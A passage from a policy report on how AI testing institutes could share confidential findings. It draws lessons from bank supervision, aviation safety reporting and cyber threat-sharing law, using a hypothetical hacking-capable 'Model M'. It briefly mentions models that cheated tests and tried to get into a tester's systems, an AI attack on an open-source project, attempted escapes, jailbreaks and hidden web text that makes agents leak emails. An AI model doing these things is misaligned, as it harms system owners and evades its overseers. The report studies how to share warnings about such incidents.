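The OCC also proposes to stop claiming that it owns everything it has written about a bank. It would still own information in its possession, but its property right in information held elsewhere would extend only as far as its restrictions on sharing. It would also drop a reference to criminal penalties, citing recent case law and the administration's policy against overcriminalisation. In a 2022 case about leaked Medicare plans, a federal appeals court ruled that a health agency's confidential regulatory information was not "property" under the theft statute. Prosecutors today might find it harder to obtain guilty pleas like those in the Goldman case.

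The proposals treat foreign recipients inconsistently. A bank could share information freely with a foreign affiliate, but a service provider would have to be incorporated in the United States, partly because the OCC worries that confidentiality contracts would be hard to enforce abroad. An AI institute that hires a foreign security firm would have the same worry, and more reason to be careful if its files contained an exploit.

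The Conference of State Bank Supervisors (CSBS) points out that a bank may mistake a state agency's confidential information for the FDIC's and share it under the FDIC's looser rule. The state then loses control of its own finding. The problem would be worse with AI files, because one transcript might contain a developer's secrets, a contractor's test and another government's technique. Each part would need a label showing who had to approve its release.

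Supervisors may also have fewer findings to share in future. In August the OCC and FDIC finalised standards that direct examiners to focus on material financial risks (Sanneh, 2026, *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures*). The standards could remove trivial complaints, but some of the criticisms of Silicon Valley Bank concerned weak management and might not have seemed urgent until depositors started withdrawing their money.

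### Could AI institutes copy the banks?

The statute would be the easiest part to copy. A version of section 3109 for AI could let a testing centre send findings abroad without a developer's consent, once the recipient had promised confidentiality. It would need to name AI testing institutes, because "regulatory or supervisory authority" might exclude AISI. The protection for incoming findings would also need rewriting, because it depends on a foreign law that forbids publication, and AISI's duty of secrecy may come only from its agreement with a developer.

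Colleges could also work for AI if each covered a single developer. The international testing network does not try to do this. A college for Model M's developer might have a core of two or three governments that see the transcripts and a larger group that sees only the conclusion and scores. Members would get to know the company's models and staff over several launches, much as bank supervisors get to know a bank.

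But a supervisory college needs a home supervisor, and for most leading AI developers that would be an American agency. Host countries would depend on it for access, as Britain found in its September dispute with the White House. That dispute resembled the conflict D'Hulster described between home and host bank supervisors, even though there was no financial crisis at the time.

Originator control would need to let regulators pass on warnings without first asking permission. Bank supervisors can usually act on a finding themselves, for example by making a subsidiary hold more cash. A regulator that learns about Model M may have to tell hospitals and power companies so that they can act. Asking the original institute for permission could use up much of the month before launch. The institute should therefore send both a confidential finding and a short warning that every recipient may pass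 on immediately.

Other advantages of bank supervision would take much longer to reproduce. A bank needs a licence and cannot refuse an examination, so a leak may make it less candid but does not end the supervisor's access. AISI and the American centre could lose their access after a leak. Bank supervisors have also worked together through the Basel Committee since the 1970s and share definitions of capital and liquidity. AI institutes are much further behind, as their mismatched maths scores in 2024 showed.

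Bank supervision is also a much less useful guide to protecting hazardous detail than to protecting trade secrets. A leaked examination report can ruin the bank it describes, and perhaps frighten depositors elsewhere, but nobody can use it to rob other banks. A leaked exploit from Model M's file might work against thousands of companies. For that part of the file, AI regulators would gain most from adopting bank examiners' newest practice, which is to read sensitive material where it is held and take no copy.

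## How does aviation learn from reports without exposing who made them?

Almost anyone can read many aviation safety reports, whereas bank supervisors protect a finding by limiting who may read it. Aviation can share these reports widely because a trusted intermediary first de-identifies them, removing the details that show who or what each report is about. A trusted intermediary is a body outside the regulator and the industry that receives raw reports and releases only processed results. In the United States, NASA does this for reports from pilots and other aviation staff, and a non-profit called MITRE does it for airlines' flight data.

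### Why pilots report to NASA

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountaintop on its approach to Dulles Airport near Washington, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks before, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), no system existed for getting such details to pilots at other airlines.

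The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, started a reporting programme in the spring of 1975. But the FAA can also fine pilots and suspend their licences. According to AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, the agency recognised that this would make people reluctant to trust the programme, so it asked NASA to receive the reports. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976, with FAA funding.

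NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes what happens to a report:

1. The reporter fills in a form. The top part, called the identification strip, holds their name and contact details.
2. Two analysts read the form within five working days. Most analysts are experienced pilots, controllers or mechanics.
3. If the report describes a hazard that someone should fix, NASA sends a de-identified alert to whoever has the authority to fix it.
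4. An analyst may phone the reporter to clarify what happened.
5. NASA returns the strip, stamped with the date, and keeps no copy.
6. Analysts remove any other identifying details and add the most useful reports to a public database. NASA then destroys the originals.

NASA has to make any follow-up call to the reporter before it returns the strip bearing their name and contact details, because afterwards it no longer knows who filed the report. Anyone who hacks NASA or takes it to court after that can't find out from it either. The FAA said in 2021 that NASA had never breached the reporting system's confidentiality.

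NASA now generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month, up from about 400 in the early days, and has received a total of over 2.3 million. In February 2026, it received 8,846, including 4,695 from airline and air-taxi pilots but only 260 from mechanics. Staff cannot study every report in depth. InvestigateWest reported in an older article that they fully processed only about 20%.

NASA cannot order anyone to fix a problem. It issued 36 alerts that February and had to rely on the recipients to act. They sometimes do. After a 2023 alert about confusing markings, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge the painted X on a piece of closed pavement and move it nearer the runway.

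### What the pilot gets in return

Pilots who report to NASA get two kinds of protection, which FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out. First, the FAA may not use the report, or anything derived from it, to punish them. Second, they may escape a penalty even if the FAA learns of the violation some other way, for example from a controller who saw it on radar. The FAA can still find that the pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's certificate if all of these are true:

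- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation in the previous five years.
- The pilot sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it.

A pilot who wants the waiver has to reveal that they filed a report, because they use the returned strip to prove when they filed it. Pilots who think a controller noticed their mistake therefore have the most reason to file, which probably skews the reports towards mistakes that someone else could see.

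Without removing the names, NASA passes reports of crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA, and reports of accidents to the FAA and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates crashes. The promise of confidentiality therefore covers near misses and ordinary errors, but not accidents or crimes.

Air traffic controllers have a separate voluntary reporting programme. *Voluntary Revelations* (Rosenkrans, 2012) reported that controllers had sent far more reports since it began, and that NASA officials found the reports more candid and detailed. This suggests that a programme's terms affect how much and how openly people report, though the officials were judging candour by impression.

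### How airlines pool their flight data

An airline learns from its own flight recorders and its staff's safety reports, but it would not want competitors or FAA inspectors to browse them. In October 2007 the FAA and the industry set up Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS) to pool this material. Seven airlines joined at the start, and more than 220 operators of airliners, private aircraft and helicopters have now joined, according to ASIAS. Data from 46 airlines alone cover over 99% of US airline operations, by MITRE's count.

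MITRE holds the airlines' data and combines them with radar tracks, weather records and air traffic procedures. According to ASIAS, a board with members from government and industry has to authorise each analysis.

| Who | What they may see |
|---|---|
| The airline that supplied the data | Its own data, and how it compares with a de-identified average |
| Other airlines | The average and the results of joint studies, but none of the first airline's data |
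| MITRE's analysts | The pooled data, for authorised studies |
| FAA inspectors | No confidential data for use in overseeing an airline |
| Regional safety groups abroad | Definitions of the safety measures, and aggregate results |

ASIAS has helped fix some hazards before anyone died. At Denver, aircraft approaching two parallel runways kept setting off collision warnings. A joint FAA and industry team assessed the risk with analysis from ASIAS, and in 2022 the airport gained a new approach path that kept the aircraft further apart. The effort took about ten years.

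The airlines' terms also have a drawback. In 2021 the FAA still did not give its inspectors the national trends from ASIAS, which could have helped them decide what to check. The air traffic control organisations in the trade body CANSO work under similar terms, which bar them from using each other's safety data for oversight, competition, punishment or lawsuits (CANSO, 2024).

AI testing institutes could copy the practice in the last row of the table right away. If they gave each other precise definitions of, say, an attempted escape, each could count such attempts in its own tests and share only the totals.

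### What the international rules require

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, sets standards in annexes to a 1944 treaty. Countries must follow them or tell ICAO where their rules differ.

Annex 13 covers accident investigations. The country where a crash happened normally leads, and the countries that designed, built, registered and operated the aircraft may each send a representative. Investigators work only to prevent accidents and do not assign blame. Witness statements and cockpit recordings stay out of other proceedings unless an authority decides that the benefit of disclosing them outweighs the harm to future investigations. A country that receives a safety recommendation from another has 90 days to say what it will do or why it will not act.

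Annex 19 requires each country to run a mandatory and a voluntary reporting system, and to protect voluntary reports. If a country finds a hazard in its safety data that would interest other countries, it must also tell them as soon as possible, once they have agreed how to protect the information. AI governance has no equivalent duty. Members of the international AI testing network promised only to share results "as appropriate".

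EU Regulation 376/2014 requires people to report safety occurrences and protects those who do. Pilots, engineers, air traffic controllers and others must report listed kinds of occurrence within 72 hours, normally to their employer. The employer then has another 72 hours to tell the national authority, which must not record personal details in its database. National databases feed a central European one, which aviation authorities across the EU can search.

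Under the regulation, authorities may not bring proceedings over an unintentional violation that they know about only because someone reported it, although national criminal law still applies. Employers also may not punish staff for what they report. Both protections have exceptions, including for wilful misconduct. The database rule hides people's names but does not require authorities to hide the airline's, so European regulators can usually still see which company has a problem.

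### Has reporting made flying safer?

Flying has become much safer since the 1970s, but it is hard to tell how much reporting contributed. In 2007 a joint government and industry safety team announced that the fatal accident rate of US commercial aviation had fallen by 83% in a decade. Data sharing through ASIAS can explain little if any of that fall, because ASIAS began only that year. ASRS operated throughout the decade, but training, cockpit warning systems and much else also improved over the same period.

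The better evidence comes from individual changes. NASA says its reports contributed to the 1981 rule that bars crews from unnecessary conversation during take-off and landing, and to the development of automatic collision warnings. It also acknowledges that the number of accidents prevented is "unknowable".

The number of reports is a poor measure of safety because people choose whether to file them. NASA treated a surge in reports in 2023 as a sign of a healthy safety culture, according to AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect ‘Healthy Safety Culture’*. In 2025, monthly reports to a programme for charter operators fell from 210 in January to 146 in June. The organisers said that flying might have become safer or that staff might have reported less (AIN, 2025). If both a rise and a fall can be good news, the count alone is weak evidence of safety. A regulator that judged the safety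 of AI developers by how many incidents they reported would penalise the most honest one.

### The warnings before the Washington collision

On 29 January 2025 an army helicopter and an American Airlines flight collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people on board. Pilots had been reporting close calls there for years. Homendy (2026), in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, told Congress that ASIAS had found 85 such reports in one airline reporting programme between February 2020 and October 2024, or about 18 a year.

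Radar data showed a bigger problem. Between 2018 and 2025, helicopters on two of the area's routes came within 500 feet of an airliner an average of 5.6 times a month, or about 67 times a year. The radar and report counts don't measure quite the same thing, and pilots also filed reports elsewhere, but the gap fits Homendy's point that voluntary reports are unlikely to capture every event. The FAA had not used some of this radar data to look for collision risks before the accident.

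*Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (Price, 2026) explains why so many reports achieved little. There was no standard definition of a close encounter, and early estimates of the number of encounters conflicted. Each organisation could see only some of the data. Helicopter operators did not know that their aircraft had set off collision warnings in airliners' cockpits, and the army's safety system recorded no near misses in the area. Controllers feared retaliation if they raised problems.

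Confidentiality worked here, since the pilots kept reporting. But according to the NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington*, the FAA did not act on the data, or on recommendations from local controllers and helicopter operators who had raised concerns about the routes. AI institutes that share warnings could avoid some of this inaction by adopting Annex 13's rule that the recipient must reply by a deadline. Officials could still decide not to act, but they would have to explain why in writing.

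### How regulators failed to share the danger of the 737 MAX

Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX, crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people. Less than five months later, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed, killing 157 (JURIST, *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe*, 2020). In both cases, a faulty sensor led flight-control software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly.

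In November 2018, after the first crash, the FAA issued an emergency directive that told pilots how to respond to the fault. In December its engineers estimated that without a software fix, the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its life, or roughly one every two or three years. They had assumed that 99 crews in 100 would respond correctly. The FAA expected Boeing to change the software within months and let the aircraft keep flying in the meantime.

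Other regulators received the directive but apparently not the estimate. The public saw the estimate only in December 2019, nine months after the second crash, when a US House committee released it. ICAO's rules require the country that designed an aircraft to send its mandatory safety instructions to countries where airlines fly it. The rules do not clearly require that country to send the risk analysis behind the instructions. An official in Ethiopia who read the directive would have learned what pilots should do, but not how likely the FAA thought another crash was.

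That number might have changed what other regulators did. They were willing to act without the FAA. China grounded the 737 MAX the day after the second crash and the EU followed a day later, both before the United States. But they might have agreed with the FAA that the directive was enough until the fix arrived. Fortune (2020) quotes the House committee's harsher conclusion that Boeing and the FAA "gambled with the public's safety" after the first crash.

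Boeing had also kept information from the FAA. In August 2017, it discovered that an alert to warn pilots when two of these sensors disagreed worked on fewer than 20% of the aircraft. According to the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*, Boeing put off the fix until 2020 and didn't tell airlines or pilots. By the time of the Lion Air crash, it had delivered about 200 aircraft with the fault.

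Boeing and the FAA both argued that the alert was not critical to safety, but Indonesian investigators concluded that its absence had left the Lion Air crew less aware of what was happening. A Boeing employee authorised to act for the FAA knew about the fault and had agreed that the fix could wait, but the FAA itself did not find out.

In 2019, experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities reviewed how the FAA had approved the Boeing 737 MAX. They found that the FAA had not properly understood the aircraft's MCAS flight-control software, partly because Boeing had described it in fragments across different documents. Among their 12 recommendations, they asked the FAA to review how it assesses risk after a fatal crash and to share safety information with other countries afterwards as fully as it could.

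The case shows the risk of an AI institute sending only its conclusion abroad. If the institute that tested Model M tells other governments only to "apply the recommended safeguards", they will not know whether this is routine advice or an emergency. They would also need its estimate of the danger and the main assumptions behind it, which the institute can share without revealing how to carry out the attack.

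### Could AI have its own version?

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which the state's governor commissioned, supports a system for reporting harm that AI causes after release. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) argue in the report that existing regulators could deal with many of the problems this system would uncover. GovAI's brief goes further and calls for safe harbours and independent investigations.

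The first difficulty is finding an organization to play NASA's role for AI. Of the three federal bodies that take voluntary reports under the October practices, NIST comes closest, because it does not punish anyone. The NSA is an intelligence agency, so foreign companies and governments may hesitate to send it details of their weaknesses. The Frontier Model Forum could not do the job, because its members are the developers. A non-profit in a position like MITRE's might work better, if governments and developers both paid for it and neither could direct its findings.

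AI reports are also harder to strip of sensitive details. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) draws on 23 experts to work out what a report on an attack against an AI agent should contain. Its list includes the agent's memory, the tools it used and how much freedom it had. Investigators may need these details to reproduce the incident, but the same details can expose personal data and the company's intellectual property. The paper leaves the right balance between reproducibility and confidentiality as an open research question.

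They also warn that attackers might target the reporting system. NASA limits this risk by destroying the original reports. An AI intermediary that did the same would lose the logs it needed to check whether a new model had the same flaw. If it kept them, its collection of working attacks from many companies would be an extremely attractive target. De-identification would not make the collection safer, because an attacker can copy an attack without knowing the victim's name.

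Aviation's protection is narrower than proposals to separate reporting from liability often suggest. The ASRS waiver covers a person's inadvertent mistakes, so it would not have covered Boeing's deliberate decision, as a company, to put off fixing the alert. American law also keeps the NTSB's accident reports out of lawsuits for damages, but victims' families can still sue and use other evidence. An AI law that followed aviation closely would protect the report but leave the developer legally responsible for what it did. Under such a law, California could still have sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in.

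Independent investigators are the part of aviation most worth copying. The NTSB is separate from the FAA, so it could name the FAA's failures as a cause of the Washington collision. In AI, the organisations involved in an incident usually investigate it themselves, as AISI and Anthropic did after Mythos 5's attack on an open-source project. METR could investigate the Hugging Face break-in only because OpenAI allowed it.

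An AI investigator would need the legal power to demand logs, and companies would have to keep them. EU rules for high-risk AI systems will require keeping logs for at least six months, but Pustozerova and colleagues point out that this may be too short if an attacker corrupts an agent gradually.

### Why a handful of developers is harder to hide

Removing names from reports protects AI engineers less than it protects pilots. Thousands of pilots could have reported a badly marked runway, but a report that an unreleased model had escaped from a particular kind of test might point to a single company, and perhaps to a team of a dozen people. The engineer's employer could still work out who wrote it.

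In AISI's study of cheating models, leaving out a model's name did little to protect its developer. The model, which tried to get into AISI's own systems, was one of only five, from two companies. Averages would not hide much either, because with so few developers, each could subtract its own result and learn a good deal about the others.

This matters less for the many businesses that use AI agents. If an agent at a hospital opens records it was told not to touch, an intermediary can warn other users without naming the hospital. A system like ASRS would suit these reports well, and it could start before the leading developers agree to take part.

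A warning about Model M has to name the model, because network operators need to know which one is dangerous. In aviation, the FAA's directives name the aircraft, even though NASA conceals the pilot's identity. AI institutes could likewise name the model and protect the employee who raised the alarm. An intermediary could protect that employee better by holding the report until similar ones arrived from other companies, but the warning might then come after Model M's launch.

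## What have cyber information-sharing bodies achieved, and what carries over to AI?

A warning about Model M would have to reach the hospitals, banks and power companies that attackers might use the model against. Many of them already belong to an information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC), a body through which organisations in one industry warn each other about cyberattacks. ISACs can spread a warning quickly, and American law protects the companies that contribute. But a government system that relies on the same law has struggled to attract contributors, even though taking part is free.

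### How an ISAC works

President Clinton called for such centres in a 1998 directive, and American banks opened theirs, FS-ISAC, the following year. Electricity, health care, aviation and other industries now have their own. When a member spots an attack, its security staff send the centre technical traces known as indicators, such as the internet address the attack came from or the fingerprint of a malicious file. They may also explain how the intruder got in. The centre's analysts pass this on, usually without naming the victim, so other members can block the same attack.

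Banks pay FS-ISAC dues that rise with their size. MS-ISAC, which serves American state and local governments, relied on federal money until September 2025 and has since moved to paid membership. SC Media's *Center for Internet Security partners with OpenAI for AI cybersecurity pilot* (2026) reports that many local governments have fewer than five dedicated security employees. Some of the places that most need a warning may therefore be least able to pay for one. The non-profit that runs MS-ISAC has started a pilot in which these governments use OpenAI's technology to find weaknesses in their systems. The pilot could help them a lot, but MS-ISAC would be in an awkward position if it later had to warn its members about an OpenAI model.

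An AI testing institute could use ISACs straight away to send a short warning, without having to find the right person at every hospital. Several ISACs, including FS-ISAC, have members in many countries. But ISACs would be unsuitable for sharing the exploit from Model M's file, because a centre with thousands of members is very unlikely to keep it secret.

### Traffic lights for Model M

ISACs and government cyber teams mark what they send with the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP), a set of labels that tell recipients how far they may pass something on. FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, published the current version, TLP 2.0, in 2022. A month before launch, the institute might label its file like this:

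| Label | Who may see it | Parts of Model M's file |
|---|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Only the individuals in the exchange | Transcripts, the working exploit, model internals |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know | Scores, test method, elicitation techniques |
| TLP:AMBER | The same people, plus the organisation's clients who need to know | The conclusion, with advice for network operators |
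| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's wider community, but not through public channels | General advice on which kinds of weakness to fix first |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone | Nothing yet; after launch, the conclusion and scores |

Under TLP 2.0, an organisation that receives information marked TLP:AMBER may share it only internally and with its clients, meaning those who receive cybersecurity services from it. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre could plausibly treat a hospital as a client, but a testing institute abroad might have no clients. If so, and it received the conclusion under TLP:AMBER, it could not warn anyone outside its own organisation without the sender's permission. The sender should therefore list the operators that each recipient may warn.

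TLP:RED causes a similar problem for the exploit. *Traffic Light Protocol*, a guide from the security team at the Italian energy company Enel, reserves RED for information that recipients cannot act on without significant risk to privacy, reputation or operations. The exploit fits that description. But the foreign institute wants the exploit so it can repeat the test, and an official who receives it under RED can't show it to the engineers who would run that test. Those engineers would have to be part of the exchange from the start.

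The only way a sender can enforce the labels is to stop sharing. FIRST wrote in the protocol's first version that TLP was not a classification scheme, did not cover encryption or handling, and was not intended to affect freedom of information laws. A RED label on Model M's transcripts would not stop a journalist from requesting them or an official from keeping them on an ordinary laptop. Recipients may also treat a label as less strict than it is. CERT.br (2022), Brazil's national response team, listed among the protocol's unsolved problems how to keep AMBER from becoming GREEN in practice.

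AI institutes should still adopt the labels, because they are free and security staff around the world already know them. The institutes would also need a written confidentiality agreement, preferably backed by law, for anything marked AMBER+STRICT or RED.

### What the 2015 Act protects

Company lawyers used to worry that sharing news of an attack would lead to lawsuits. Congress responded with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. It offers four main protections, which Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) and the statute itself set out:

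- Courts must dismiss lawsuits against a company for sharing a threat indicator in the way the Act requires.
- Competitors do not break antitrust law by exchanging indicators or helping each other deal with a threat.
- Nobody can use federal or state public records laws to obtain what a company has shared under the Act.
- Governments may not use a shared indicator to regulate a company's lawful activities or take enforcement action over them, though it may inform cybersecurity rules.

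In return, companies must remove personal information unrelated to the threat. A company also keeps its trade secret protection when it shares information with the federal government.

AI regulators would find the limit on regulatory use the hardest to accept. If a developer disclosed a flaw under such a rule, a regulator could learn that a model was unsafe and be unable to act on the report. But the rule in the U.S. Code (2015) covers only lawful activities, so it does not excuse a company that has broken the law. A similar rule for AI could let regulators act on evidence they obtained some other way.

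The Act helps much less with sharing abroad. It protects companies that share with each other or with American authorities, but its definitions exclude foreign governments, so a developer that sent an indicator directly to AISI could not count on that protection. The federal government can pass indicators on, and its automated sharing system has foreign government partners. The safest legal route from an American developer to a British tester is therefore through the federal government, which Britain might find uncomfortable after September's dispute over access to models.

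### A law that keeps expiring

Congress limited the Act to ten years, and it expired on 30 September 2025. Companies went without its protections for six weeks, according to *The Case for Long-Term CISA 2015 Reauthorization* (2026), an article from the American think tank CNAS. Congress then extended the Act to 30 January 2026, let it lapse again for a few days, and revived it until the end of September. *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that a further stopgap had moved the expiry date to 11 December. As of early December, the Act is in force but will expire in less than a week unless Congress extends it again.

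The dispute is mostly about online speech rather than cybersecurity. Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, will support a long renewal only if it bars the government from pressing social media companies to restrict speech (Roll Call, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026). Both parties have supported bills to extend the Act through 2035. Banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to attach the extension to the annual defence bill (DiMolfetta, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, 2026).

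The lapses are a rough test of how much the protections matter. The Congressional Research Service had warned that private exchange of threat information might collapse without them. Michael Daniel, head of the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of security companies that share intelligence, told Roll Call in October that he had not seen "too much change", though he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new organisations from starting to share.

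This is weak evidence that the protections are unnecessary, because the lapses were short, most companies probably expected a renewal, and members of an established alliance already trust each other. AI developers are more like the newcomers Daniel described. A lawyer deciding whether to approve a new sharing programme can't rely much on a protection that might lapse in a week.

### Is a jailbreak a cyber threat indicator?

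The protections cover only "cyber threat indicators" and defensive measures. The U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2024) defines an indicator as information needed to describe or identify things such as a security vulnerability or a method of defeating a security control. A security control must protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of an information system or the information in it. Congress wrote this with stolen passwords and malicious software in mind, and the Congressional Research Service notes that the Act does not specifically address AI.

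The definition therefore fits some AI findings much better than others. A jailbreak, for example, is a prompt or trick that gets round a model's safeguards. Whether it meets the definition may depend on what the safeguard was meant to prevent.

| Finding | Does it count? |
|---|---|
| An exploit that Model M wrote for a flaw in common network software | Yes, it describes a security vulnerability |
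| Hidden text on a web page that makes an AI agent leak its user's emails | Almost certainly, because it defeats controls that protect the user's information |
| A jailbreak that gets Model M to help with hacking | Arguable: the safeguard protects information systems, but other people's |
| A jailbreak that gets a model to help make a biological weapon | Probably not, because the safeguard protects people and not an information system |
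| The conclusion that Model M can break into company networks | Probably not, because an ability is neither a vulnerability nor an attack |

Another weakness in the case for jailbreaks is that the law does not treat an action as a cybersecurity threat if it only violates consumer terms of service. A customer who talks a chatbot into giving a forbidden answer may have done only that.

So the Act gives the clearest protection for sharing the exploit, the most dangerous part of Model M's file to circulate, and the least for sharing the bare conclusion, which network operators need most. Sharing the conclusion would still be legal in most cases, but the developer would have to rely on ordinary law if sued.

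Daniel thinks there is a good argument that the current definitions cover much of what AI needs. He would still like Congress to update them, for instance to include distillation attacks, in which someone trains a model on another model's answers to copy its abilities. An AI update should also name dangerous capabilities. Otherwise, each developer's lawyers will have to decide whether a hacking ability like Model M's is an "attribute of a cybersecurity threat", a catch-all phrase in the definition, and cautious lawyers will probably say no.

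### One contributor supplied most of the data

The best evidence on whether legal protection produces useful sharing comes from Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS). CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, set up this free service in 2016 so that companies' and agencies' computers could exchange indicators directly. DHS OIG's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), an audit by the inspector general of CISA's parent department, gives these figures:

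| Year | Participants | Indicators and defensive measures shared |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 188 | 1.7 million |
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 150 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 million |

The number of participants fell by 65% between 2020 and 2024. The number of indicators fell by 93% between 2020 and 2022. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reports that the drop in indicators was largely because one federal agency stopped sharing over unspecified security concerns.

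The 2024 recovery depended largely on one private security platform, which joined that March. It supplied 89% of the indicators in the collection open to all participants and 83% of those in the separate federal collection. Without its contributions, the 2024 total would have been below 2.3 million.

The indicators may not have been very useful either. DHS OIG (2020) found that CISA had attracted more participants and shared more indicators but had made limited progress in improving their quality. DHS OIG (2022) found much the same for 2019 and 2020, the two years with the most participants. Participants interviewed for the 2025 audit called the service useful, but only 10 of the 135 the auditors approached gave feedback, and satisfied users may have been more willing to reply. CISA spends about $1 million a month on the system.

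Commercial threat data have problems too. In 2020, Xander Bouwman and colleagues compared indicators from two leading paid services. Even for 22 hacking groups that both services tracked, the indicators overlapped by only about 2.5% to 4% on average. Each service may have covered only a small part of a large threat, in which case pooling their data would be valuable. But buyers could not easily tell whether either service covered the part that mattered to them.

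Economists had predicted the shortage of contributors. In 2003 Lawrence Gordon, Martin Loeb and William Lucyshyn published a model in which every company gains if all of them share security information, but each gains more by using what the others share and contributing nothing. Without some incentive, they all share too little. The 2015 Act makes sharing less risky but does not provide that incentive. It gives federal agencies no power to demand indicators from companies, or to withhold government indicators from those that never contribute. The Cyber Threat Alliance, a private body, requires its members to share.

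AI institutes could apply the Alliance's rule to the detailed parts of a file. A government that wanted other countries' transcripts and elicitation techniques would have to contribute some of its own or help in another way, such as by supplying test questions in its own language. But the rule shouldn't apply to warnings. Kenya may have no finding to offer in exchange for the one about Model M, yet its hospitals would be in just as much danger.

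The AI testing network is vulnerable to losing a single contributor, much as AIS was. If Britain lost access to unreleased models again, few other members could replace its results.

### What the Frontier Model Forum's members share

Six companies have built the closest thing to an ISAC for frontier models. Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed a voluntary agreement in March 2025 through the Frontier Model Forum. They may share three kinds of information:

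- flaws in models, such as jailbreaks and corrupted training data
- threats to models, such as people trying to steal or manipulate them
- dangerous capabilities, such as help with weapons, hacking or acting autonomously

Unlike the 2015 Act, the agreement clearly covers Model M's hacking ability. The model's developer could tell the other five companies about it but would not have to.

The agreement also limits recipients to nine uses of the shared information, including testing models, improving safeguards, detecting misuse and planning for incidents. A company may use what it learns to create training data that closes a known safety gap, but not to make its model more capable in general. This restriction would be hard to enforce, because engineers can't unlearn an elicitation technique, and one that brings out a dangerous ability might also help a rival get better results on harmless work.

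Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes early, informal steps, such as alerting researchers at other companies to jailbreaks that Anthropic was publishing. By February 2026 the members had exchanged collections of jailbreaks and used the arrangement to develop test data on cyber and biological risks, according to the Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. In May the Forum called the first year's results "promising" and said the sharing had led to concrete safety improvements at member firms.

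Outsiders can check the agreement's scope but not its results. The Forum has published the categories and permitted uses, but its updates do not give the number of findings shared, how long they took to arrive, which companies contributed or what anyone changed as a result. One company might be supplying nearly everything, as happened with AIS, and the public would not know.

Two months after Anthropic's Mythos 5 attacked an open-source project, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra repeated the attack in simulations. The public record does not show whether Anthropic had warned OpenAI through the Forum, or whether a warning would have helped.

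People know about AIS's weaknesses because the 2015 Act required inspectors general to review the sharing every two years. The Forum could hire an independent auditor to count its exchanges and check a sample of the improvements, without publishing any jailbreaks. Until it does something like this, its claims about results will remain plausible but weakly supported.

The Forum plans to bring in other frontier developers first. It also intends to "explore" sharing with governments, but has announced no date or terms. Companies have some reason to hesitate, since a finding sent to a government could become subject to public records requests or lead to enforcement. But if the Forum's members share a warning about Model M only among themselves, they can improve their own models, while the power grid and hospital operators who need to patch their networks won't receive it.

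### Could sharing break antitrust law?

Antitrust law forbids competitors to make agreements that restrain trade. Exchanging technical information about a threat is normally legal, and the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Sharing Model M's file would carry more antitrust risk because it would show rivals how capable the model was, and perhaps when it would launch. If several developers then delayed their own models, customers could argue that the developers had secretly agreed to do so.

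Chatbot subscribers already made a related argument when they sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September 2026 (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). They allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement when they publicly supported slowing AI development. A company could share a test finding without promising to slow development, but the suit will probably make lawyers at these companies more cautious about any contact with a competitor.

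The companies' leaders disagree about how serious an obstacle antitrust law is. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce consulted for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

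A narrow antitrust exemption for specified safety findings, modelled on the 2015 Act, seems better than guidance alone. Guidance would help, particularly if it set out which parts of a test finding competitors may exchange. But it would not have prevented the September lawsuit, because it only indicates what regulators are likely to do and does not bind private plaintiffs. The Act's antitrust protection is written into law and applies to private suits too. The main danger of an exemption, which guidance would avoid, is that companies might use safety as cover for fixing prices or shutting out smaller rivals.

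Developers can reduce the risk without waiting for Congress. They can share the finding without prices or launch plans, and let each company decide alone how to respond. They can also send the finding to a testing institute, which would then warn the other developers.

### Gold Eagle and the missing AI centre

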